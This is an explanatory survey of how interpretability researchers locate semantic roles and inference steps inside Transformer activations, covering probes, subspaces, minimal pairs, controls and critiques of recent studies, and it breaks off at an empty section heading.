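# Locating and separating reasoning operations inside Transformers, and testing the evidence

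## What it means to locate and separate a reasoning operation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internal states and parts of neural networks to learn how the networks arrive at their outputs. Some of them study reasoning in Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They look for the places where a model represents who did what to whom in a sentence, or where it performs a step such as negating a statement or drawing a conclusion from two premises. They also ask whether different steps occupy different parts of the model, so that someone could change one step without changing the others.

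Reasoning operations are hard to locate and separate inside a Transformer because its internal states are long lists of unlabeled numbers. A pattern in those numbers can closely track a reasoning step without playing any part in it.

### How a Transformer processes text

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The language model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers. At this point "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and in "money at the bank". The model's layers then adjust each vector based on the surrounding words, and by the end the two vectors for "bank" are far apart.

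Models stack 12 to 96 or more of these layers, also called blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer.

Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position a head computes a query vector, and it compares this query with a key vector from the same position and from every earlier one. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the vectors' length in dimensions. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The head then outputs the weighted sum of a further set of vectors, the values:

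weight of position j = softmax(query · key j / √d)

output = sum over j of (weight of position j × value j)

Finding where a model works out a relation requires choosing a token position as well as a layer, and the right position may not be that of the word being interpreted. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". "It" refers to the chicken, but would refer to the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide". A model that processes text from left to right has no access to "tired" when it processes "it", so the model can determine the referent only at a later token.

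The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither kind of component overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there, and this running sum is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one layer as:

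new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that, because of this design, components can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. If an early layer works out that the courier is the one who delivers, and a later layer needs that fact, the fact has to be somewhere in the activations between them, which is why researchers search there. But because each layer adds to the stream, what layer 5 writes stays in the sum unless something cancels it, so a researcher may find at layer 20 a result that the model computed much earlier.

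### Semantic roles and inference steps

Take the sentence "The courier delivered the package with the truck". Its predicate is "delivered", and the courier, the package and the truck are its arguments, the participants that the predicate connects. Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, uses the term predicate-argument structure for this relation between an event and its participants. Each participant has a semantic role. By the definitions in lecture slides from TTIC, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, an agent is the volitional causer of an event, a theme is the participant that the event most directly affects, and an instrument is something that serves to bring it about. In the notation of Penn (2025), in *Syntax and Interpretation*, the sentence becomes:

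deliver(agent=courier, theme=package, instrument=truck)

Many sentences share this structure, including "The courier used the truck to deliver the package". The noun phrase "the courier's delivery of the package by truck" has it too. Jurafsky and Martin (2015), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, make the same point with a purchase of stock, which a writer can describe with "sold", "bought" or "purchase". Sentences with the same word order can also have different roles. "The courier delivered the package with the label" has the same word order as "The courier delivered the package with the truck", but the label belongs to the package and isn't an instrument. A model therefore has to work out the roles, since neither word order nor the word "with" determines them.

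An inference operation is a step that turns premises into a conclusion, or that changes how two sentences are logically related. Modus ponens is the standard example. From "if P, then Q" and "P", it yields "Q":

- If the courier delivered the package, the customer signed for it.
- The courier delivered the package.
- Therefore the customer signed for it.

Zhang distinguishes formal inference, whose validity rests on logical structure alone, from material inference, which rests on what the words mean. In Zhang's example of material inference, the premises are that temperature is a measure of heat energy and that temperature changes can cause evaporation. The conclusion that changes in heat energy can cause evaporation is sound, but the same pattern applied to microscopes and viruses yields the absurd conclusion that changes in microscopes can cause a disease. A model trained on ordinary text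 could reach a correct conclusion by either kind of inference, so if every test item has a plausible conclusion, a high score does not show that the model performs formal inference.

A single example often involves both roles and inference steps. Given that an animal requires oxygen for survival and that a bird is a kind of animal, a reader concludes that a bird requires oxygen for survival. Zhang describes the reader as finding the argument "animal" in the first premise and replacing it with "bird". The operation acts on the predicate-argument structure, so a model that carried it out this way would first need some representation of that structure.

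### Subspaces and projection

A subspace of activation space is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding a given set of directions. Its rank is the number of independent directions it contains. Through the origin, a line has rank 1 and a plane has rank 2. In a model whose activations have several thousand dimensions, a researcher might propose that a subspace of rank 10 holds the information about who the agent is.

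Orthogonal projection splits an activation into the part inside a subspace and the part at right angles to it. For a single direction u of length 1, the part along u is (h · u)u. Let the activation be h = (2, 1, 3) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then:

- h · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2
- The part along u is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0).
- The remainder is (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

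The dot product of the remainder with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the remainder has no component along u. For a subspace with more than one dimension, the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. The part of h inside the subspace is UUᵀh, and the remainder is h − UUᵀh.

Subspaces are a natural unit of search because attention heads already work with them. In the original 2017 Transformer, each activation had 512 dimensions, but each head compared queries and keys with only 64, so it could respond to at most a 64-dimensional subspace of each activation. In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) point to heads that find the previous token using a subspace that encodes only position.

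The same work shows why subspaces that are independent in theory can still interfere with each other in a running model. Most current Transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to an attention head. The vector h above has length √14, or about 3.74, so dividing by that length shrinks its part along u from 2 to 0.53. If the last coordinate of h, which is unrelated to u, changes from 3 to 6, the length rises to 6.40 and the rescaled part along u drops to 0.31. Menary and colleagues prove that this interference disappears only if the subspaces are at right angles and the part of the activation in each of them always has the same length. In models that they trained to add numbers, artificial changes of up to about 10% in the vectors' lengths made attention jump to a different token about 1% of the time.

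### Locating is not separating

Localisation means finding the layers, components or subspaces that carry a given piece of information or computation. Disentanglement is the degree to which changing one represented factor leaves the others unchanged. A researcher can have either without the other. Suppose negation and modus ponens both depend on the same four heads in layer 15. The researcher has located both operations quite precisely, but switching off those heads would damage both. If each operation were instead spread over thirty layers but used its own directions in each, the two would be poorly localised but well disentangled.

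*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) treats locating and separating as successive steps. It first finds circuits, the subnetworks responsible for particular abilities, then compares them by how many parts they share and by how well a circuit found for one task accounts for another task.

Representing the result of an operation also differs from carrying the operation out. *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) raises this distinction for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. "The courier did not deliver the package" and "The courier kept the package" both contradict "The courier delivered the package", the first through negation and the second through a different verb. A model could represent both simply as "contradiction"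 and answer correctly every time, without representing which change produced the label.

Modus ponens has the same problem. If an activation clearly encodes "the customer signed", the model may have combined the two premises, or it may have copied whatever followed the comma in the "if" sentence. Replacing the second premise with "The courier lost the package" distinguishes these cases, because modus ponens no longer applies but copying still gives the same output.

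### Six claims about a subspace

When a paper announces that it has found the subspace for an operation, it may mean any of several things:

1. *Readable*: a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can tell from the subspace which role or operation an input involves.
2. *Separable*: the activation changes that go with one operation fall mostly outside the subspaces of the other operations.
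3. *Effective*: changing the activation inside the subspace changes the model's output.
4. *Necessary*: if one removes what the subspace carries, the model no longer gives the answer that the operation produces.
5. *Sufficient*: what the subspace carries is enough for that answer, even when the rest of the activation says nothing about it.
6. *Ordinarily used*: on inputs that nobody has edited, the model puts the operation's information into the subspace, and later components compute the answer from it.

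A probe can read a direction perfectly even if no later component responds to it, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activation and the behaviour, so the two correlate without one causing the other. In their example, a successful probe shows that a model's refusal of harmful requests can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal.

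Separability is a geometric property of activations, and it can result from simple differences in wording. For example, prompts for modus ponens contain "if" and prompts for negation contain "not", and these words may well push activations in perpendicular directions regardless of how the model then uses them.

An effect on the output is stronger evidence, but a direction can have an effect without carrying the operation. Suppose that the activation's component along u is 2 on every normal input, whichever operation the text calls for, and that a later layer raises the score for "yes" in proportion to it. Raising the value to 5 makes the model answer "yes" far more often, even though the value never distinguished one operation from another. Combining the three findings doesn't solve the problem either. A direction could track the word "if", be orthogonal to the direction for "not", and change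 the answer when pushed, and so pass all three tests without the model performing modus ponens.

Published work does not always keep these claims apart. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case, and argue that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary, with verbs such as "encodes" used in too many senses, rather than to unreliable findings.

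In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of family trees, metro maps and three other domains, and decoded the relations between the entities from a subspace of the activations. Intervening on that subspace also shifted the models' predictions. These two kinds of evidence, decoding and intervention, leave open whether the models could have made their predictions without the subspace.

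Ablation tests whether a subspace is necessary by removing the variation inside it, and retention tests whether it is sufficient by removing all other variation. The results can differ sharply. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 50 national flags and asked it to name each country's capital. The researchers replaced the flag with a grey image and then restored only the internal components related to the country. In one setting this recovered about 85% of the answers, but the components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples. For most flags, then, the components were enough to produce the answer, but the model could also reach it another way.

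Average results can hide such a split. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a task in which a model receives a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must produce "moon". The conference version, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, reports that restoring one shared subspace after corrupting the input recovered performance, and that ablating the subspace made performance much worse. This is good evidence on both counts, but average performance does not show whether the same inputs passed both tests.

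Even a subspace that passes both tests on every input doesn't quite fit the ordinary use of the term. Ablation can leave the model in a state that no real text produces, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the operation. The subspace might also hold something that every answer needs, such as the information that the text is asking a question.

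## Building inputs that differ in one operation

To find where a model handles negation, a researcher needs inputs that call for negation and inputs that don't. If the two sets also differ in topic, length or correct answer, a difference between their activations could come from any of these. Researchers usually avoid this with minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that are identical except for one change. "The courier delivered the package" and "The courier did not deliver the package" form a minimal pair for negation. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what the sentences share, such as the courier and the package.

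Even this pair differs in more than negation, since the second sentence is two words longer. In the pairs that Aljaafari and colleagues built for six semantic operations, negation raises the median sentence length from 6 tokens to 8, while swapping a word for its antonym leaves it at 5, so a probe could tell some of the operations apart by length alone. Adding a third sentence, "The courier did indeed deliver the package", controls for length because it has as many words as the negated version but no negation.

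### Crossing role with position

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations encode semantic roles, and collects 100 active sentences like "The doctor treated the lawyer". The agent always comes first, so a classifier given only whether a noun comes first or second can label every agent and patient correctly. The researcher then adds 100 passive sentences like "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", in which the agent comes second. The rule "first means agent" is right for the actives and wrong for the passives, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance.

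This is a small factorial design, in which every value of one factor occurs with every value of another. The design is counterbalanced if the combinations are equally common. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) built families of four sentences that cross a person's role with their position. After each sentence, they asked a model who treated someone and compared the probabilities of the answers "doctor" and "lawyer". The last column gives the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which is positive if the model favours "doctor".

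| Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Sentence | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent | first | The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| agent | second | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| patient | first | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| patient | second | The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

Because the design is balanced, simple averages separate the two factors. The mean is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a difference of 10.25. Moving the doctor from second to first position changes the mean by only 0.88. Dawlah and colleagues repeat the crossing in other constructions, including relative clauses, so the result doesn't depend on the passive.

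Crossing the cues prevents any single one from identifying the agent, but a combination still can. In these four sentences, position and the presence of "was" together always identify the agent. This is acceptable because English grammar marks the roles this way, and a model that combines the two cues is working out who did what. The choice of probe matters, however, because a probe flexible enough to combine position and voice could compute the role itself from activations that encode only those two cues.

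Word meanings can also reveal who did what. In "The boy kicked the ball", a reader can identify the agent without using grammar. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses reversible sentences, such as one about a tiger punching a panther, in which either participant could plausibly do the punching. The paper argues that collections of natural text probably contain few sentences in which such shortcuts fail.

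### When the answer gives away the operation

Suppose a dataset has six operations in equal numbers. Three of them always change the correct answer to "contradiction", and the other three always change it to "neutral". A classifier guessing at random identifies the operation correctly one time in six (17%). A classifier given only the answer label can rule out three operations and guess among the rest, so it is correct one time in three (33%). The label alone doubles its accuracy, even though the classifier cannot distinguish between operations that produce the same label.

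The dataset of Aljaafari and colleagues has this structure. Negation, antonyms and changed quantifiers always produce contradictions, while more general terms, more specific terms and sibling terms (such as "designers" for "engineers") always produce neutral pairs. Their classifiers identified the operation with 84.8% to 99% accuracy at the best layers, well above the 33% that knowing only the label would give. When the researchers trained classifiers on pairs with one label at a time, where chance is also 33%, accuracy averaged 54% for contradictions and 66% for neutral pairs.

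So the activations carry some information about the operation beyond the label, but how much is less clear because the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. A classifier with 95% accuracy across six operations must also average about 95% within the two label groups. The two analyses presumably differed in their layers, features or training, and the lower figures can't simply replace the higher ones.

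A cleaner design would pair every operation with every label, which Aljaafari and colleagues leave to future work. For negation this is possible if the premise varies:

- After "The courier delivered the package", adding "not" to "The courier delivered the package" turns an entailment into a contradiction.
- After "The courier kept the package", the same edit turns a contradiction into an entailment.
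- After "The truck is red", the pair is neutral before and after the edit.

With only entailed sentences as starting points, as in the existing dataset, negation can never yield anything except a contradiction.

### Nonsense words and held-out templates

No one has written anything about invented words, so a model can't recognise a conclusion about them as true without inferring it. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) gave models facts and rules about one character and asked whether a further statement followed. One version used facts like "Batman is kind", and the other replaced the adjectives with strings of random characters, as in "Batman is a#d}". Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 65% with the random strings, while GPT-5 answered everything correctly in both versions.

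A tokeniser cuts random characters into unusual fragments, which Claude Opus 4.1 may have had trouble keeping track of, so this result doesn't establish that the model had been relying on the meanings of the words. Pronounceable nonwords are a less disruptive substitute, and *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) uses them in one of its tests of conditional arguments.

Test items also have to come from templates that were not used to fit the probe. Suppose a researcher writes five sentence templates for valid arguments and five for invalid ones, then makes 100 items from each by changing the nouns. If the researcher sets aside a random 20% of the items for testing, nearly every template will appear in both parts. A probe can then score 100% on "unseen" items by learning which template goes with which answer, without any information about validity itself. This problem, called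 template leakage, can be prevented by holding out whole templates, provided that they include both valid and invalid arguments. Kean and Boix-Adsera exclude three of their 14 template families from fitting, and separately test new items from the families used in fitting.

Words can leak the label in the same way. When Dawlah and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same pair of people, such as doctor and nurse, the probes read the role from the last token of the sentence with 98.9% accuracy in Qwen3.6-27B. On a pair not seen in training, accuracy was 28.3%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Testing only on familiar pairs would therefore have suggested that roles could be decoded almost perfectly. The researchers attribute the below-chance result to their probing setup, since it appeared for every part of the activation they tested. Part of the problem may be that the last token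 does not mark which of the two people the label refers to. Probes at the token for the person in question did transfer to new pairs, but their accuracy was only 59% to 64% across three models.

### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, though its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. People often judge the second kind of argument valid because they agree with its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) documented the same tendency in language models.

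Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of this conflation in the models' activations. They combined the 64 premise patterns of classical syllogisms with 10 sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They wrote each combination in a plausible version, with a true conclusion, and an implausible version, with a false one, for a total of 1,280 syllogisms, about 42% of them valid. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

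When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, its accuracy depended heavily on whether logic and plausibility agreed:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The content effect is the average accuracy where the two agree minus the average accuracy where they conflict. Here it is 99.0% − 64.2%, or 0.348 as a proportion. Across the ten models it ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without chain-of-thought prompting, and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

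To find a validity direction, the researchers averaged the activations just before the answer over all syllogisms that the model called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. They obtained a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements true or false. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the two models they examined most closely, the similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where both directions could reliably control the model's answers. The validity direction's similarity to directions from two control tasks, judging whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another, was only −0.17 to 0.13. Steering with the plausibility direction also flipped many validity judgements, and vice versa.

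Bertolazzi and colleagues then asked whether models with more closely aligned directions were more biased. Over 57 combinations of model and prompt, they fitted this equation, with a small adjustment for each model:

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (if the model answers at once)

A rise of 0.1 in similarity therefore goes with a rise of about 0.056 in the content effect. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95% interval for the coefficient from 0.10 to 1.01. Alignment can't be the whole explanation, because chain-of-thought prompting greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity.

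Part of the direction shared by validity and truth may represent approval, because "valid" and "true" are both approving answers. The control tasks rule out an effect of two-way questions in general, but neither requires the model to endorse an argument or a statement. Reversing the answers, for instance by asking whether an argument is flawed, would help separate approval from validity and truth.

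The second concern is that the researchers grouped syllogisms by the model's answers rather than by the correct ones. They did this to capture what the model treats as valid, but it leaves true and false conclusions unevenly split between the groups. If the four groups in the table were equally large, about 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classifies as valid would have true conclusions, against 33% of those it classifies as invalid. The validity direction would then contain some plausibility even in a model that represented the two separately. This contribution would be larger in more biased models, so it could produce some of the association between alignment and content effects.

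The choice of premises creates another shortcut. The 27 patterns that permit a valid conclusion always appear with one, and the other 37 never do, so the premises alone determine the answer. For example, nothing follows from two negative premises, and that rule covers 16 of the 37. All 64 patterns occur in both the training and test sets, so the test can't show whether the validity direction would generalize to a new pattern.

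Finally, the researchers tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation in the true-or-false task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy hardly changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. Accuracy here is the average of the scores on the agreeing and conflicting cases, and the content effect is the gap between them. The figures therefore imply that accuracy on the conflicting cases rose from 64% to about 79%, but that this gain was mostly offset by a fall from 99% to about 86% on the agreeing cases.

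Qwen3-14B did better, as its content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The paper reports the same accuracy for this model with chain-of-thought prompting, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. In both models, the added vector also reflects everything else that differs between the two tasks, including the length of the input and the words of the question. A smaller content effect is therefore weak evidence that the vector separates validity from plausibility.

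### Keeping only the items that a model answers correctly

Many researchers discard items that a model gets wrong before they look inside it, because there's little point in searching for the mechanism of modus ponens in a model that can't do modus ponens. But this filter can undo a balanced design. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 100% of the valid syllogisms with true conclusions and 28.7% of those with false ones. It correctly judged about 81% of the invalid syllogisms with true conclusions and 93% of those with false ones. If the four groups started out equal in size, guessing "valid" whenever the conclusion is true and "invalid" whenever it is false would be right 50% of the time. Among the items that survive the filter, the same rule would be right 64% of the time.

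Researchers can restore the balance by sampling equal numbers from each group after filtering, or by keeping a family of sentences only if the model gets every member right. Both methods shrink the dataset and limit the finding to the easier cases. The mechanism may fail on the discarded items, or the model may still use it there while something else overrides its result.

The filter also lets lucky guesses through. If a model can solve 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, it will get about 80% right, and about a quarter of those correct answers will be lucky guesses.

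## Reading semantic roles and reasoning steps from hidden states

A researcher can run the model on a balanced set of inputs, record its activations (which many papers call hidden states), and train a probe to predict the role or operation from them. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Most researchers use a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, because it adds little computation of its own.

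### Training and scoring a linear probe

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows a typical recipe. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a noun is the agent, the probe outputs a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, with each coordinate rescaled to a standard range. The vector w holds one weight per coordinate, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

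Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which averages −log p for the positive examples and −log(1 − p) for the negative ones. A penalty on the squared weights keeps them small. Without it, a probe with 4,000 weights and 500 training examples could almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were random. The recipe also puts all activations from one question together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe might recognise questions from training, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

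Several of the studies below score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two agents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other nouns score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent has the higher score in five of the six pairs of an agent and a non-agent. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

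A high AUROC can coexist with many false alarms if positives are rare. In a test set of 480 reasoning steps that includes 60 deductions, an AUROC of 0.937 means a deduction scores below about 26 of the 420 other steps on average. For this reason some researchers also report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of the items flagged by the probe that are positives, and recall is the share of all positives that it flags. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which is 0.125 here.

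F1 combines precision and recall at a single cut-off:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 suits probes that select words. If the right answer is "the dog" and the probe selects "the dog took", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

### What each control rules out

A probe may score well because it has memorised which words go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

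A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on random tags to 80.6% and barely lowered the score on real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off inputs during training, didn't reliably help.

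Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a language model that predates most Transformers, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present, as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probe read activations from an untrained model.

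Many recent studies use a weaker version of this control and shuffle the labels among examples. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for instance, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline, while the real probes were nearly perfect on most tasks. But a probe trained on shuffled labels has learned nothing that could carry over to new examples, so it should score at chance on them whatever the activations contain. This control can therefore reveal errors in the evaluation, but not whether a probe recognises words instead of operations.

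An untrained model with the same architecture is a useful comparison because even random attention weights mix information from different tokens. If a probe does just as well on the untrained model, its accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training.

Text-only classifiers test whether the words alone would be enough. A common choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. The comparison comes out differently from study to study:

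- *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicted from the first step of a solution whether the solution would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.787, which was 0.197 above TF-IDF, though on only 89 examples.
- In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), probes that tracked the lock status of files had no clear advantage over TF-IDF.
- Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether an answer was correct. Their probe reached 0.81, but a text classifier with just eleven features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The difference fell short of the 0.05 that they had set in advance as the minimum.

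How much a probe appears to add can depend on the baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe beat TF-IDF by 0.11 but beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141).

Probes for reasoning steps need a separate control for position in the text. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could partly predict how far along a model was in its reasoning. Solutions usually begin with the given facts and end with the answer, so a probe for "final answer" could be detecting only that the text is nearly over.

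Limiting the probe's capacity matters because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a flexible enough probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is in the activation, because a weighted sum may not be able to extract it.

### Who did what to whom

Probing for roles goes back to at least 2019, when Ian Tenney and colleagues used edge probing. They trained a classifier to predict a label from the vectors for one or two stretches of text, such as the semantic role that connects two stretches. In the same year, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced structural probes, which learn a linear map that makes the distances between word vectors match the distances between words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both studies found that models encode a good deal of linguistic structure, but they tested mostly natural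 text, where word meanings often reveal the roles.

Denning and colleagues used reversible sentences to remove that shortcut and got much weaker results. They wrote sentences about giving in 12 grammatical constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They then trained a linear classifier to predict whether two sentences had the same giver from the difference between their activations. When trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, the classifier's accuracy was mostly below 60% across BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. Accuracy at the best layer, which was in GPT-2, ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out.

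This design may understate what the activations contain. Suppose a model moves an activation by +1 along some direction when the man is the giver and by −1 when the woman is. The difference between two sentences is 0 if the giver is the same, and +2 or −2 if not. No linear classifier can separate 0 from values on both sides of it, unless the sentences in each pair always come in the same order. The study identified the roles more reliably from attention patterns, with 79% accuracy for one head in BERT.

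Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much role information a model acquires just by learning to predict text. They trained four Transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their test data, QA-SRL, expresses roles as questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "Where did someone take a walk?" is the location. The model receives the question and then the sentence, and two linear functions score every token as a possible start or end of the answer.

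The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the model's layers kept their random initial weights. In the second, the layers were trained on Wikipedia and then frozen. In the third, the whole model continued training on the questions (fine-tuning). The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column is from a stricter test, described below.

| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Random layers | Frozen layers | Fine-tuned | Gain over random layers | Gain in stricter test |
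|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 12.1 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 14.3 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 18.1 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 18.6 | 3.6 |

Frozen layers pre-trained on Wikipedia score 12 to 19 points higher than random layers. Fine-tuning adds another 8 to 21 points, and this gain grows faster with model size than the gain from pre-training. Pre-training accounts for 60% of the total improvement in the smallest model but only 47% in the two largest.

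However, the token embeddings still train in the frozen condition, so it isn't an ordinary linear probe. In the largest model, the embeddings have about 23 million trainable parameters, compared with about 1,500 in the two linear functions. The researchers allowed this because the input contains a token that had not served as a separator in the models' earlier training. In the stricter test, they trained only that token's embedding and the linear functions. The gain shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and was not statistically significant in the two smaller ones.

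Most of the 12 to 19 points therefore depends on adapting the embeddings. The frozen layers must still contribute, since "dog" has the same embedding in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". But the adapted embeddings may make those layers process the sentence differently from how they process ordinary input. Separate probes on each layer, without any adaptation, reached 10% to 26% F1, and probes on the embeddings scored about 10 points lower than those on the layers. This supports a modest version of the claim, that pre-training puts some useful information into the layers.

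It is unclear how much of that information concerns roles. A model can answer a "when" question by finding a time expression and a "who" question by finding a person. Pre-training probably teaches a model which words name times and people, and that would raise F1 even if the model confused the agent with the patient. Testing on reversible sentences, which still make sense when the agent and patient are swapped, would show whether the model distinguishes the two roles.

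Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual neurons that respond to particular roles. They selected the feed-forward neurons whose activity best distinguished the roles, set their weights to zero, fine-tuned the model and measured F1 on questions about each role. Removing agent neurons lowered F1 by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Removing time neurons lowered F1 by 2.4 to 4.9 points across all model sizes. They concluded that agent neurons are useful in smaller models but interfere in larger ones.

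The evidence for interference is weak. Each figure comes from a single run, and the scores were already very low. The 14.4-point gain raised the largest model's score on agent questions from 9.6% to 24.0%. Before any removal, its F1 over all roles in this test was 5.4%, although a model of the same size scored 65.8% in the main experiment. Removing neurons from a model that performs this badly can't show much about which neurons the task needs.

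Replications with five runs each on existing models are more convincing, though they left out the fine-tuning after removal, so they measured something slightly different. Removing agent neurons lowered GPT-2's score by 9.4 points at 124 million parameters and by 0.8 points at 355 million. In the Pythia models, the change was −8.3 points at 70 million parameters, −1.5 at 160 million and +0.5 at 410 million, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the last figure. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. So agent neurons become less important in larger models, but in these two families their effect shrinks to almost nothing, with no clear sign that they interfere.

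### Eight operations in written solutions

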